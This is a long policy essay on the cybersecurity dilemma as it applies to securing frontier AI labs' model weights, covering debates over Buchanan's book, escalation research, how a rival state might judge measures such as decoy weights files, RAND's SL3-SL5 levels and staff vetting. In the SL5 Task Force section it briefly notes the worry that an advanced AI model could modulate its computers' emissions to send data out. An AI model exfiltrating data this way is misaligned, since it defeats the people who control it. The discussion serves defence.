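Kello mainly objects that Buchanan's book is almost entirely about states. Private hackers were prominent in the cyberattacks on Estonia and Georgia, and teenagers caused the alarm in 1998. Kello thinks more attention to such people would have strengthened Buchanan's case, since they can make governments afraid of each other when neither has done anything.

Nina Kollars, another of the roundtable's reviewers, suspects they might have the opposite effect. Skilled hackers move in and out of government work, and some Chinese hackers reportedly worked for the army during the day and for themselves in the evening. The WannaCry malware, which disrupted hospitals in 2017, seemed to come from a group with links to North Korea, but it was unclear how far the government had directed it. A state that cannot tell whether a foreign government ordered an intrusion may decide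 not to retaliate.

Buchanan replied that states can do things no individual can. The United States has secret arrangements with telecommunications companies, and in 2015 China used its national internet filter to attack the software site GitHub. That is true, but Kollars was asking mainly about uncertainty, and a powerful state may be just as unsure as a weak one about who sent an intruder. What the victim already believes about the state it suspects probably matters more. A government that expects an attack from Iraq will assume the intruders in its networks are Iraqi, and one that wants to avoid a quarrel can blame criminals.

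The objection applies differently to AI labs because an American lab may not lawfully do what Tailored Access Operations did. Buchanan's reasons for breaking in therefore apply to the government that protects the lab. If a Chinese hacking unit found that Americans had broken into its machines shortly after an attempt to steal a lab's model weights, it would have little reason to suspect the lab.

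### Does good defence need break-ins?

Slayton questions whether defence is so weak that it needs this kind of help. She argues that it makes no sense to say that attackers or defenders have the advantage in cyberspace as a whole. It is much easier to get into a network connected to the internet than into an isolated one in a hostile country, and well-run organisations can defend themselves more cheaply. By Buchanan's own account, most successful intrusions use known flaws that the owners could have repaired. Hurd cites the 2015 theft of millions of American government employees' personnel records, which succeeded largely because the systems were old and did not require a second proof of identity at login.

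Buchanan agreed with Slayton that the balance between attackers and defenders depends on who is facing whom. He replied that policymakers' beliefs create the security dilemma, and that many policymakers, including Barack Obama, have believed that attackers have the advantage. His prediction that states will break into each other's networks therefore survives, but the claim that they need to is weaker. If ordinary repairs would stop most intruders, a government could do a lot more to secure its own networks before breaking into another state's, and Buchanan himself proposes stronger basic defences as one remedy. Repairs help less against the state services that most worry AI labs, because the best of those can use unpublished flaws.

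Slayton also doubts that fear of other states explains everything. Military agencies that speak of the attacker's advantage are often asking for money and authority, and security companies profit from anxiety. States also break into networks for reasons unrelated to protecting their own. The United States and Israel sabotaged Iranian centrifuges to prevent an Iranian bomb, and China steals industrial secrets to get richer. So a government that finds an intruder and assumes the worst may be right, in which case it is not facing a security dilemma.

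### Do intrusions lead to conflict?

Jon Lindsay, the roundtable's remaining reviewer, accepts that both attackers and defenders have good reasons to break in, but doubts that this makes war more likely. An intruder who tries to cause damage and fails reveals the method of entry and can no longer use it to spy, so an intruder who can do both will usually prefer to keep spying. A state that discovers deep intrusions may also conclude that it would lose a war, and make concessions. Lindsay points to the Cold War, when the superpowers spied on each other constantly and each learned what the other cared about. Buchanan opens a chapter with a U-2, an American reconnaissance aircraft, flying over Soviet territory by mistake during the Cuban missile crisis, and Lindsay responds that the flight did not start a war.

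Other political scientists have reached similar conclusions. Joshua Rovner sees competition in cyberspace as largely an intelligence contest, with different rules from a military one. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan argue that cyber operations are poor tools for escalation because they may not be ready when a crisis comes and their effects are often limited. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), by Jason Healey and Robert Jervis, brings this work together and adds an example from June 2019. After Iran attacked oil tankers and shot down an American drone, Donald Trump called off airstrikes that might have caused 150 casualties but let a cyber operation against Iranian computers go ahead. Iran did not respond with violence, as he had expected.

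Rival states also appear to show restraint in cyber conflict. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness looked at 126 pairs of rival states between 2001 and 2011 and found cyber conflict in only 20 of them. In later work with Benjamin Jensen, they found that rivals tend to respond only to minor incidents, usually in kind, and aim to check the intrusion without escalating.

In experiments, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked members of the American public how they would respond to attacks that did the same damage, such as destroying a power plant, by different means. People were far less willing to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear one. The Monkey Cage (2018), a political science blog, described a survey experiment in which 800 respondents chose to limit escalation about 43 percent of the time. That is weaker support, since it is less than half, and the result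 seemed to depend on the type of regime involved.

In Schneider's wargames with American officials and military personnel, players avoided cyber operations early in a crisis because they thought them too provocative, and later because conventional weapons seemed more effective. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) put 580 players through a simulated crisis between nuclear powers. Players who feared that their nuclear systems were vulnerable to hacking did not rush to use nuclear weapons first. Players who were too confident in their own ability to hack the other side posed a greater danger, because they campaigned more aggressively against its nuclear forces.

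These results test Buchanan's argument only indirectly. Kreps and Schneider told people what damage an attack had done, but a government that finds an intruder usually sees no damage and has to guess what comes next. They also asked members of the public, who do not make such decisions. The officials in Schneider's wargames did hold back, but because they expected the other side to find a cyber operation provocative. That expectation is closer to Buchanan's view than to Lindsay's.

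Healey and Jervis accept that cyber operations have so far relieved pressure between states, but think this may not last. Governments now compete over networks that their economies depend on, and that competition could set off a crisis. A crisis over something else, such as territory, could also make them more reckless in cyberspace. Once war seems likely, each side may want to use its cyber weapons quickly, before the other side fixes the flaws those weapons rely on. This makes Kreps and Schneider's survey less reassuring, because an adversary who expects Americans to react mildly to a cyberattack may be tempted to try one.

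In 1978, Jervis called his worst case "doubly dangerous", but he and Healey call cyber conflict "perhaps quintuply dangerous", for five reasons. Attackers seem to have the advantage, and observers have trouble telling an attack from defence or spying. Many states and private groups take part, and they use their capabilities all the time instead of keeping them in reserve. Even experts do not fully understand the networks involved.

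As evidence that the contest is intensifying, Healey and Jervis point to the growth of the US military's central cyber force, which did not exist in 1988. It had 25 people in 1998, about 900 in 2011 and at least 6,200 in 2018. Incidents became more serious over the same period, although few were provably retaliation for an earlier one. The staffing figures are weak evidence, because they would also have risen if computers had become more important or if agencies had lobbied well. The change in what hackers were willing to do is better evidence. Hackers had stolen emails before 2016, but publishing them to influence an American presidential election was new.

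Buchanan's best answer to his critics is that the peaceful record comes from fairly calm years. He concedes to Lindsay that no state has launched a military strike in response to a cyberattack, but he fears that a government will find an intruder during a crisis and misread a minor incident as a serious one, as American officials did in 1998. The US military defines a crisis as a situation so important that the president may consider committing forces, according to the definition quoted in the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* Major powers have had few such crises with each other since the Cold War, so there is little evidence about how these states would react. In 2025, Healey and Singh's *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation* still called this one of the most debated questions in the field.

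The cybersecurity dilemma can also do harm without leading to war. Even Lindsay thinks something like it is probably driving states to develop and spread new ways of breaking into each other's networks. A Chinese hacking unit that found the NSA on its computers would probably respond by hiding its operations better and trying to find out what else the Americans knew, rather than by starting a war. To find that out, it would need to break into more American networks.

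## What would a rival state look at to judge a lab's security measure?

Jervis's tests of immobility and surprise suit physical objects such as forts and knives, but a foreign official judging an AI lab's security has to assess mostly software and can see little of it. Six questions adapt the theory to that official's position. Jervis and Buchanan supply the reasoning behind most of them, and other writers on cyber operations supply the rest, but none of these writers uses the list in this form.

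1. Whose systems does the measure operate in: the lab's own, those of a third party that has agreed, those of a third party that does not know, or the rival's?
2. What information does it collect, and about whom?
3. Could the same access or tool do damage without a further step that the rival would see?
4. Does it work only if the owner of the system does not know about it?
5. Who runs it: the lab, a contractor, or an intelligence or military agency?
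6. How much of this can the rival see?

### Whose systems, and what information

Software that runs only on the lab's own computers is immobile, like a fort. American policy has made a similar distinction. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), by Buchanan and the political scientist Fiona Cunningham, describes a secret directive that Barack Obama signed in 2012 and Edward Snowden leaked the next year. The directive put steps taken within one's own network, such as using antivirus software, in a separate category from intelligence-gathering.

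Third parties complicate this. A cloud company that hosts a lab's models may agree by contract to let the lab watch for intruders there, and a rival has no more reason to fear that than a guard in the lab's own lobby. But hackers also route their operations through the computers of people who know nothing about it, and a defender who follows the hackers outward enters those computers first. After a break-in linked to China in late 2009, Google traced the attackers to a server in Taiwan and apparently entered it, according to the Center for Cyber and Homeland Security's *Into the Gray Zone* (2016). This report came from a task force at George Washington University on how far companies may go against hackers. (One of its chairs was Frank Cilluffo, who testified about the AI labs in July 2026.)

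If the measure operates in the rival's systems, the rival will consider which systems it is in. The computers that run power stations and waterworks hold little that a spy would want, so Brown (2015), in *Cyber Espionage or Cyber Attack*, thinks their owner might take an intruder's presence alone as a prelude to attack. Buchanan and Cunningham agree that the type of system is a hint but warn that it can mislead. In an example Brown gives, thieves reached the customer records of the retailer Target with credentials stolen from its air-conditioning contractor. An intruder in a system with little worth spying on may likewise be on the way to a more valuable one. The stakes are highest in the networks of a nuclear force. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, warns that a state could mistake spying there for an attack on its deterrent.

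The information a measure collects helps a rival state tell protection from spying. A log of which employees opened a file concerns the lab's own people and property. A profile of a foreign hacking unit's staff, tools and targets is intelligence, even if the lab compiled it only from its own records. Governments tolerate much intelligence-gathering. According to The Cipher Brief's *A Reference for Cyber Operations*, the Tallinn Manual, a study by legal experts of how international law applies to cyber operations, concludes that peacetime cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself, though the method used may be.

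Washington has tried to divide espionage further, condemning theft for companies' profit but accepting theft for national security. China answers that its economy is part of its national security. Brown doubts that anyone can apply the distinction consistently. The stolen F-35 fighter plans apparently went to a Chinese manufacturer, which presumably profited from them while improving the country's air force. A frontier AI model is also both a product and a strategic asset, so the distinction would help little here.

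### Damage and concealment

In *Escalation Dynamics and Conflict Termination in Cyberspace* (2012), Herbert Lin uses a filing cabinet to explain why spying and attack look alike. An intruder needs a way to reach the cabinet, a weak lock, and something to do once the drawer is open. In a computer, the last of these is the payload, the code that acts after entry. An intruder who means to copy the papers and one who means to destroy them take the same route and pick the same lock, and differ only in the payload. The National Academies' *Technical and Operational Considerations in Cyberattack and Cyberexploitation* (2009), which Lin edited, made the same point earlier.

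The payload can also change. Spying software needs a channel for sending back what it finds, and if that channel runs both ways, its operators can send new instructions or code. Software that was only copying files could then start destroying them. Lin imagines a government that finds such software in its critical networks during a crisis. Although the software has damaged nothing, the government could well conclude that it is under attack.

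Brown writes that spying and attack can be "indistinguishable until the denouement" and gives the example of the Sony hackers attacking the FBI instead. Investigators who noticed them early would have seen only what looked like espionage, such as the theft of counterterrorism files. Then, perhaps without warning, the same software would have started deleting data.

Yet some tools give less cause for alarm than others. In 2008 a flash drive carried malicious software into the US military's classified networks, where it looked for information and sent it out. Nobody reported that it could damage anything, so Brown sees little chance that the Americans could have misread it. That seems a bit too confident, because by Lin's reasoning investigators would also have to rule out that its operators could have sent it a more destructive payload.

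Spies can also do damage unintentionally. In an interview for Defense One's *Writing the Rules of Cyberwar* (2017), Buchanan recalled Snowden's claim that a bungled espionage operation cut Syria off from the internet in 2012. Buchanan could not vouch for the story but thought the risk of such accidents made every intrusion more threatening. Brown adds the case of spies who hid code so deep in hard drives that it survived wiping. An owner with sensitive data who discovers this has to throw the drives away, so the effect is much the same as if the spies had destroyed them.

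Concealment matters because, in Jervis's view, weapons that work only against an unprepared victim are suspect. But nearly all security hides something from somebody. A hidden camera in a lab's own corridor, for example, threatens no one outside the lab. A more useful test is whether the measure depends on the system's owner not knowing about it, as an intrusion usually does.

An intruder who makes no effort to hide can be as dangerous as a stealthy one. In 2017 the Washington Post reported that American operators were placing code in sensitive Russian systems and wanted Moscow to find it. They meant the code as a warning, but it could also have been used in an attack. Buchanan and Cunningham note that an easily found intrusion may even suggest that the intruder plans to use it soon and did not take the time to hide it.

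### Who runs it, and what the rival can see

A rival state is only partly reassured when a private company runs a security measure. States use contractors, criminals and companies as spies, according to *Shape or Deter Cyber Espionage*, and a government that does this will suspect others of it. Lin expects a similar problem with patriotic hackers, private citizens who join their country's conflicts without being asked. A rival may assume that their government sent them, and may dismiss that government's attempts to stop them as insincere.

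A rival that finds a lab's contractor in its network can't assume the contractor keeps to the legal limits that bind the lab. The Carnegie Endowment's *Private Sector Cyber Defense* (2017) described a growing global grey market in aggressive defensive services. The Center for Cyber and Homeland Security mentions anecdotal evidence that American firms have hired Israeli firms to do what American law forbids.

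If an intelligence agency runs the measure, the rival must also consider what else the agency does. In 2020, General Paul Nakasone headed both the NSA and Cyber Command, the US military's hacking force. An outsider who traced an operation to the NSA would have had some reason to wonder whether it served the NSA's work or Cyber Command's.

The rival often cannot find out the answers to these questions. As Lin observes, a government can prepare a cyberattack in secret with few people and little equipment. A rival can see a lab's fence and read its published policies, but it cannot see what the lab's monitoring software records, and it may not detect an intrusion into its own network. If it does detect one, it is likely to do so during a crisis, when governments search their networks harder. Software that intruders planted long before then looks like part of the crisis.

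### When the answers conflict

A rival state should give the most weight to where a measure runs and how much damage it could do. States judge threats mainly by capabilities, as Kello points out, and an intruder's promises give little assurance because, as Buchanan and Cunningham argue, an operation that began as spying can later turn into preparation for attack. After Russian hackers got into Pentagon systems in 2015, Ash Carter, Obama's last defense secretary, said it could not be good to have anybody inside, "whatever their motivation". Location is also the easiest fact to establish, since owners know which machines are theirs.

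A rival state would next look at who runs the measure. Suppose the NSA monitors a lab's network with the lab's consent. This cannot damage anything in China, but China would be right to regard it as a source of intelligence about its hackers. If a private firm instead broke into a Chinese military computer, the firm's private status would do little to reassure the military, which could not be sure the firm was really private and would still have an intruder in its system.

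The kind of information collected is most useful when nobody has broken in and the rival wants to know whether the measure is meant to protect the lab or to spy. Concealment should count least because it mostly depends on where the measure operates. Intruders have to hide because they are in someone else's systems, which isn't a concern for a lab that puts alarms in its own.

How much of the measure a rival can see affects how confident it can be in all its other answers. States that cannot tell offence from defence tend to assume the worst, so a rival usually treats a question it cannot answer as if the answer were bad.

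This ranking is a judgement, and circumstances can change it. Healey and Jervis argue in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* that whether a cyber operation worsens a dispute depends on the political conditions around it. A rival may also reason less carefully than this. Buchanan and Cunningham found Chinese writings that recognise how hard it is to tell an attack from preparation for one, but none that discuss how this confusion could escalate a crisis. They had few Chinese sources, so officials may have considered the danger in private.

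### Published scales of active defence

*Into the Gray Zone* has the best-known scale for measures of this kind. It places active defence between ordinary protection, such as firewalls, and offensive hacking, and ranks 11 measures by their impact and risk. The mild end includes sharing information about threats and using honeypots, which are decoy servers that let defenders watch intruders. Hunting for intruders in one's own network ranks a little higher. The middle includes gathering intelligence on criminal forums and using beacons, which are pieces of code hidden in a file that alert its owner if it is stolen. The aggressive end includes shutting down networks of hijacked computers, locking files on machines that hold stolen data, and "rescue missions" to get the data back.

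The task force also suggested judging a measure by when a defender uses it, its purpose, its effect on data, where that effect occurs, who authorised it, and whether the defender is competent to carry it out. Location and effect appear among the six questions as well. But the task force wanted to help American companies and officials decide what to allow, while a rival wants to know what to fear. Those aims lead to different rankings. (Broeders (2021) places private active defence at the point where domestic and international security meet.)

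The two approaches differ most on the government's role. The task force would permit the most aggressive measures only in close cooperation with the government, because officials and courts can prevent abuses. That makes sense domestically, but an American court order would do little to reassure Beijing, and official involvement would make the measure look more like espionage. Even information sharing, the least aggressive measure on the scale, looks more suspicious from abroad when an intelligence agency is among the recipients.

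Intent is also hard to use as a test. The task force says a rescue mission differs from hacking back because the defender wants to recover data, not inflict damage. But its report also lists hacking back to retrieve stolen data as an offensive act. Obama's directive relied on purpose too, which the owner of the computer being accessed can't observe. It defined "cyber collection" as intelligence-gathering for reasons other than preparing an attack.

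Nuala O'Connor, another of the task force's chairs, dissented on this point. She would draw the line at unauthorised access to someone else's computer, partly because intent is hard to judge "on the receiving end". She also worried about harm to bystanders, recalling that Microsoft disrupted service for about five million people when it moved against two networks of hijacked computers. Her test is closer to what a rival can observe. In *Computer Network Exploitation vs. Computer Network Attack*, Schneier goes further and calls cyber-espionage a form of attack because it involves breaking in. Victims often feel the same way, but this definition would put reading a file in the same class as wrecking a power station, and governments treat those differently.

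Risk and ambiguity can also come apart. The scale puts sanctions and criminal charges near its aggressive end, although they require no one to enter a rival's network. They may hurt the rival, but it will know who imposed them and why. (The investigation behind them can be more intrusive.)

The terms on these scales are no more reliable than the rankings, because sources define them differently. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, confines active defence to the defender's own network, as Buchanan does. Kello uses the term for neutralising threats in an adversary's or a neutral party's computers. Lin notes that people also use it for punishing an attacker, which can include sanctions and even missile strikes. *Passive Hack-Back Strategies for Cyber Attribution* (2025) calls a technique "passive" if the attackers set it off themselves, on their own side. A rival state would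 therefore learn almost nothing from a lab's announcement that it practised only "active defence".

### A decoy weights file

Suppose a lab stores a fake weights file near the real one, and a foreign intelligence service steals the fake. The lab could have built the decoy to raise an alarm inside the lab's network when someone accesses it, to report the address of the outside machine that opens it, or to run code on that machine.

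| | **Raises an alarm in the lab** | **Reports an outside address** | **Runs code outside** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whose systems?** | The lab's | The thief's, or a bystander's | The thief's, or a bystander's |
| **What information?** | Someone touched the file | Where someone opened it | Whatever the code can reach |
| **Could it do damage?** | No | No, if it can only send an address | Possibly |
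| **Hidden from the system's owner?** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Who runs it?** | The lab | The lab, but an agency may get the address | The lab, but an agency could take it over |
| **What can the rival see?** | Very little | The file, and perhaps its message | The file, but perhaps not code added later |

With the internal alarm, every answer favours the lab. The lab owns the network and knows about the alarm, even though the thief does not, and it learns only what happened on its own premises. *Into the Gray Zone* compares this kind of beacon to a burglar alarm. The foreign service may regret being caught, but the file poses no threat to it.

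A rival state would first see the measure differently when the decoy reports an outside address. The decoy then triggers activity on a machine that does not belong to the lab, and the lab learns something about a foreign network. The machine may belong to a bystander whose computer the thieves have hijacked. American law is unclear on such beacons, according to a legal analysis by the firm Covington & Burling for the task force. A beacon may involve access to someone else's computer without obtaining information or causing damage in the legal sense.

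Still, this is a mild form of spying. The thieves brought the file into their own network, and a decoy that can only send an address can't receive a new payload. The rival would have more reason to worry about who gets the address, because if the lab passes it to the government, the government could use it to start another operation like BYZANTINE RAPTOR, in which the NSA went from a server's address to lasting access.

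The larger change comes when the decoy runs code on the outside machine, because that code could cause damage. Even code meant only to read the machine's settings might be able to alter files or fetch more code, and its developers may lose control of it. Lawfare, summarising *Cyber Red Flags*, a paper on irresponsible cyber operations from the think tank interface, warns that operators who let AI write their malicious software may not understand how it works. British lawyers disagree about whether a defender may plant code that collects more than an address. O'Connor objected to two related measures on the American scale, "dye packs" and locking files on a third party's machine, because both put malicious software on computers the defender has no permission to enter.

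A government whose spies stole the file still has to judge what the code might do next, even if it deserves no more sympathy than a bank robber stained by a dye pack. A lab could reply that the thieves have only themselves to blame, but the theft does not make the code any less capable.

The decoy is easier to judge than most tools that reach into foreign networks because the rival has a copy. Its analysts can take the file apart on an isolated machine and check whether it can only send an address or can also run code. The check is much less conclusive if the file can fetch more code later. It also takes time, and during a crisis, an officer who notices an unexplained message leaving a hacking unit's network may not know which kind of decoy sent it and may have to advise superiors before anyone has opened the file safely.

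## Which protections stay within a lab's own premises and systems, and can they still alarm a rival?

Most measures that specialists recommend for protecting weights operate only inside the lab. RAND's benchmarks for SL3, SL4 and SL5 and the SL5 Task Force's draft standard of March 2026 mainly cover walls, locks, cables, chips and rules about who may enter a room. These measures should be the least likely to alarm a rival state. A decoy weights file, by contrast, begins to worry a foreign government once it does something on a machine outside the lab.

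### What the top three levels require

At SL3, RAND recommends at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints between any public space and the machines. Guards check for intruders about once an hour, and a team searches the premises for unauthorized devices about once a month. The lab stores the weights in a few central places, and researchers use the model through software that makes the weights hard to copy. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights if the system limits the output, up to 50 may work on them directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought these limits were far too generous and wanted to cut access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought such a cut was neither feasible nor necessary.

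SL4 must hold against state services that may know of many zero-days at once, so RAND doesn't rely on software or ordinary hardware for the most important safeguards. The lab keeps the weights on separate machines that connect to the outside only through simple, specialised hardware, and it bans phones and laptops from the room. Anyone who changes the code that handles the weights must wait at least 24 hours, which gives colleagues time to notice and object.

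At SL5 the lab cuts the weights off from outside networks, except those of models in live use, which sit inside tamperproof devices. It posts armed guards, never lets anyone work on the system alone, and inspects the machines about once a week for drill holes and swapped cables. SL3 requires two independent layers of protection, SL4 four and SL5 eight, each meant to hold even if all the others fail. In 2024 RAND thought that no lab could yet reach SL5, and that a lab would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

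The SL5 Task Force hopes to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and wants labs to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues therefore focused on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

Their buildings follow US government rules for rooms where officials handle the most secret intelligence. The protected areas have no windows unless safety codes require them, and the walls, floor and ceiling form a closed shell. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, so that nobody can slip in behind a colleague. Computers give off faint radio signals that sometimes let an eavesdropper recover data, so the rooms are shielded, and the racks that process the weights have their own additional shielding. The rack shielding has to weaken a signal by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of its power. Thiergart and colleagues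 also worry that an advanced AI model could vary its computers' emissions to send messages out, so a lab might want the shielding even if no foreign state were listening.

The lab's protected sites share a network that has no connection to the outside world. This network contains smaller networks, called "weight enclaves", that hold the weights and the few systems that need direct access to them. Code must pass tests and carry a cryptographic signature before it can run in an enclave. AI models may write research experiments faster than people can review them, so those experiments run on confined machines elsewhere in the network. Traffic between two sites goes through two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one device does not expose the traffic.

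AI accelerators, the chips that do the calculations, need protection too. In an ordinary server the main processor can often read an accelerator's memory, so an intruder who controls the server may be able to read the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that lock the rest of the server out. The chip would decrypt incoming data internally, do the calculation, and encrypt the results before any other component could read them. A key built in at the factory would let each chip prove its identity and show which software it is running. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the main processor for part of this, and commercial designs generally do not account for an attacker with physical access to the hardware. Even a well-protected chip might run a series of harmless-looking operations that together leak the weights, and nobody has fully solved that problem.

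The draft also keeps employees from acting alone. Two authorised people must be present in a protected area at all times, and an operation on the weights needs approval from two people, at least one with the lab's highest internal clearance. The lab can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither holder can use it alone.

### The cap on outgoing data

The most unusual measure is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. It works because the weights are a huge file and the text a model produces is tiny. Suppose the file takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and the only line out carries 1 megabit per second. Copying the file would take about 185 days, even if the thief used the whole line and nobody noticed. The same line could carry roughly 20,000 words of English every second, so people outside could still use the model.

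A theft could take much less than half a year, because the thief doesn't need the whole file. RAND says a model still works fairly well when each of its numbers is stored in only 4 bits. If the original uses 16, the stolen copy shrinks to 500 gigabytes and the theft takes 46 days. Many large models also have specialised parts, and RAND thinks a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities. At 4 bits each, a thief could copy that quarter in less than 12 days.

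RAND's limits are therefore much stricter. At SL4, the data leaving in a year should not exceed a small share of the size of the weights, for example 5 percent. For a 2-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or an average of about 25 kilobits per second, one-fortieth of what the line above can carry. At that rate, stealing the full file would take 20 years, and stealing the smallest useful copy would take about 15 months. At SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave a fully isolated network. For a model of this size, that is looser than 5 percent a year, but a lab at SL5 must also meet the SL4 limit.

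Thiergart and colleagues require a hardware-enforced cap on outgoing data but don't set a figure, which would depend on the size of the model and the expected attacker. They warn that the cap only works while the weights are much larger than anything the lab needs to send out. The main difficulty is training one model across several sites, because the sites would normally exchange far more data than the cap allows. Staff would have to carry encrypted disks between buildings, perhaps every day, and the team admits that this may not be practical.

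The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about capping outgoing bandwidth. Some thought a cap would be extremely useful and hardly disturb legitimate work, while others thought it would be both ineffective and crippling. Anthropic evidently agreed with the first group, since it announced such limits in May 2025 among new protections for its most capable models. But a cap would not protect small secrets. A hundred kilobytes of code describing a better training method would pass through a 1-megabit-per-second line in less than a second.

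### How the measures answer the six questions

The six questions that a rival state might ask about a security measure have mostly reassuring answers here.

| | **Guarded, shielded buildings** | **Isolated network and data cap** | **Encrypted chips** | **Two-person rules** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whose systems?** | The lab's | The lab's | The lab's, or a consenting cloud company's | The lab's |
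| **What information?** | Who goes in and out | How much data leaves | Each chip's identity and software | Who approved what |
| **Could it do damage outside?** | No | No | No | No |
| **Hidden from the system's owner?** | No | No | No | No |
| **Who runs it?** | The lab, or guards it hires | The lab | The lab, with the chip maker | The lab |
| **What can the rival see?** | The outside of the building | Almost nothing | What the chip maker publishes | Published policy, at most |

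All four groups of measures are fixed in place. Capping a cable's speed does not get a lab into a Chinese network, and requiring two people to sign for a key gives it no new means of attack. The cap is perhaps the most purely defensive measure, since it would work without recording anything about anybody.

Only the last question is hard to answer well. In satellite images, a windowless, shielded building looks the same whether it protects an AI model or houses a team of government hackers. Even if it houses hackers, it should worry a rival less than an unexplained intruder in its own network, because the building only helps the hackers keep their secrets, and they could do the same work from an ordinary office.

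Two of RAND's other recommendations are harder to class as purely internal protections. At SL4, RAND wants the security team to include top experts who can find new zero-days of worldwide importance, and at SL5 it wants a dedicated team to search for flaws that might affect the lab's systems. The purpose is defensive, but a flaw in a common operating system also exists on computers in Chinese ministries. If the lab reports the flaw to an intelligence agency instead of the software's maker, the agency may keep it for its own operations, and the US government has a formal process for deciding when to do so. Chinese law requires people who discover such flaws to tell the state before the maker, so Chinese officials may well assume that an American company does much the same.

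RAND also wants at least ten people on the team with first-hand experience of the most capable state hackers, in attack as well as defence. Many people with that experience gained it in an intelligence agency. Thiergart and colleagues thank Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the NSA who had earlier run Tailored Access Operations, the agency's own hacking unit, for contributing to their draft. Joyce is probably as well placed as anyone to advise on keeping state hackers out, but a Chinese analyst who read the acknowledgements might reasonably wonder how separate the labs and the NSA are.

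### Vetting the staff

Personnel vetting is the hardest measure to classify. A lab vets only people who work there or want to, and it has good reason to do so. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal the techniques behind AI models, and many of these methods rely on people more than computers. But vetting collects far more personal information than the other measures, and much of it concerns foreign countries.

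Thiergart and colleagues sort jobs into five tiers by how close they come to the weights. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on Standard Form 86, the questionnaire for American security clearances, which asks about foreign relatives, contacts and travel. From the third tier upwards employees must report foreign contacts, and from the fourth they must give notice of travel. The lab interviews them and people who know them, and those in the fifth tier also accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. The lab repeats the checks every 18 months for the lowest tier and every 13 months for the highest.

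RAND's recommendations for SL4 include a programme like the one the US military uses for people who handle nuclear weapons, with help from counterintelligence agencies if possible. For the most valuable techniques, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add reports on personal relationships, surveillance for signs of disloyalty, strict rules on foreign travel and, at the highest level, living quarters on site. These are estimates of what it would take to keep out the best foreign intelligence services, and no American lab is known to go that far.

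Vetting passes the first of the six questions because the lab examines its own people, and it cannot damage anyone's computers. But the information it collects can alarm a rival. A file that lists an engineer's cousins in Shenzhen helps the lab notice if somebody uses them to pressure the engineer, but it would also help an American agency looking for someone in Shenzhen to recruit. Chinese intelligence officers almost certainly know how useful such files are, because the American personnel records stolen in 2015, a theft widely blamed on China, included a vast number of these questionnaires.

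Who runs the measure could also change. Thiergart and colleagues describe private vetting as inherently limited, because a company can't search government files, and they leave open whether SL5 is possible without the government's help. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may restrict how closely a lab can monitor its staff, and nobody has settled what checks would be equivalent for foreigners and overseas offices. Government vetting would solve some of these problems, and Feith asked for it in testimony to Congress. But an agency that checks an engineer's relatives against its own intelligence also learns who they are. To Beijing, the lab's personnel office would then look like a source for American intelligence, even if the agency only wanted to protect the weights.

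Government clearances also normally require American citizenship, which would exclude many AI researchers. The think tank MacroPolo found that among leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022, slightly more had earned their undergraduate degree in China than in the United States. A lab that disqualified people of Chinese origin would lose many of its best researchers, some of them to Chinese competitors, but it would miss one of the most common ways of putting pressure on an employee if it ignored family ties.

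American labs have so far tightened their rules without going to either extreme. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that Google and OpenAI were among the technology companies vetting staff and recruits more carefully for fear of Chinese espionage. In July 2025 it reported that OpenAI had put fingerprint scanners on some doors, moved sensitive technology onto computers without an internet connection, and restricted who could discuss new models.

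The government has been less selective. In May 2025 the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said the United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. The Chinese foreign ministry called this discriminatory and said national security was a pretext. In August Donald Trump said 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome. An official in Beijing could have learned little from these statements about what the Americans were trying to protect.

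China has restricted its own researchers more openly. The Wall Street Journal reported around the start of March 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The authorities feared that travellers might reveal secrets, or that the Americans might detain an executive for leverage, as Beijing believed had happened when Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou of the telecommunications company Huawei in 2018. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and describe the trip afterwards. The Information reported the same month that some employees of the Chinese lab DeepSeek had to hand in their passports. Another travel restriction had more to do with keeping a company than with countering espionage. In March 2026, according to the Financial Times, China stopped two founders of the AI company Manus from leaving the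 country while officials reviewed Manus's sale to the American company Meta.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include travel restrictions in their list of defensive measures an American lab would need against the best foreign intelligence services. An American official might still take China's travel limits as proof that Beijing controls its AI companies and is hiding something. One real difference between the two countries is that an American engineer who dislikes the rules can resign and travel. China's practice of questioning travellers on their return is also harder to excuse as pure protection, since someone who has just met American researchers can report what those researchers said. American agencies have long debriefed travellers for the same reason.

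So only some vetting passes the six questions. Checks look protective when a lab runs them and keeps the results to itself, but not when the results go into an intelligence agency's files. A rival state will seldom be able to tell which kind it is dealing with.

### What a rival loses when a lab is secure

In Jervis's example, a householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars, but here the rival state may be the burglar. A government that was counting on stolen model weights to keep up with the United States is worse off when a lab secures them. If it only wanted to save money on research, it has no legitimate complaint. But if it fears what the United States might do with a large lead in AI, the chance of stealing the weights was a kind of insurance, which it has now lost.

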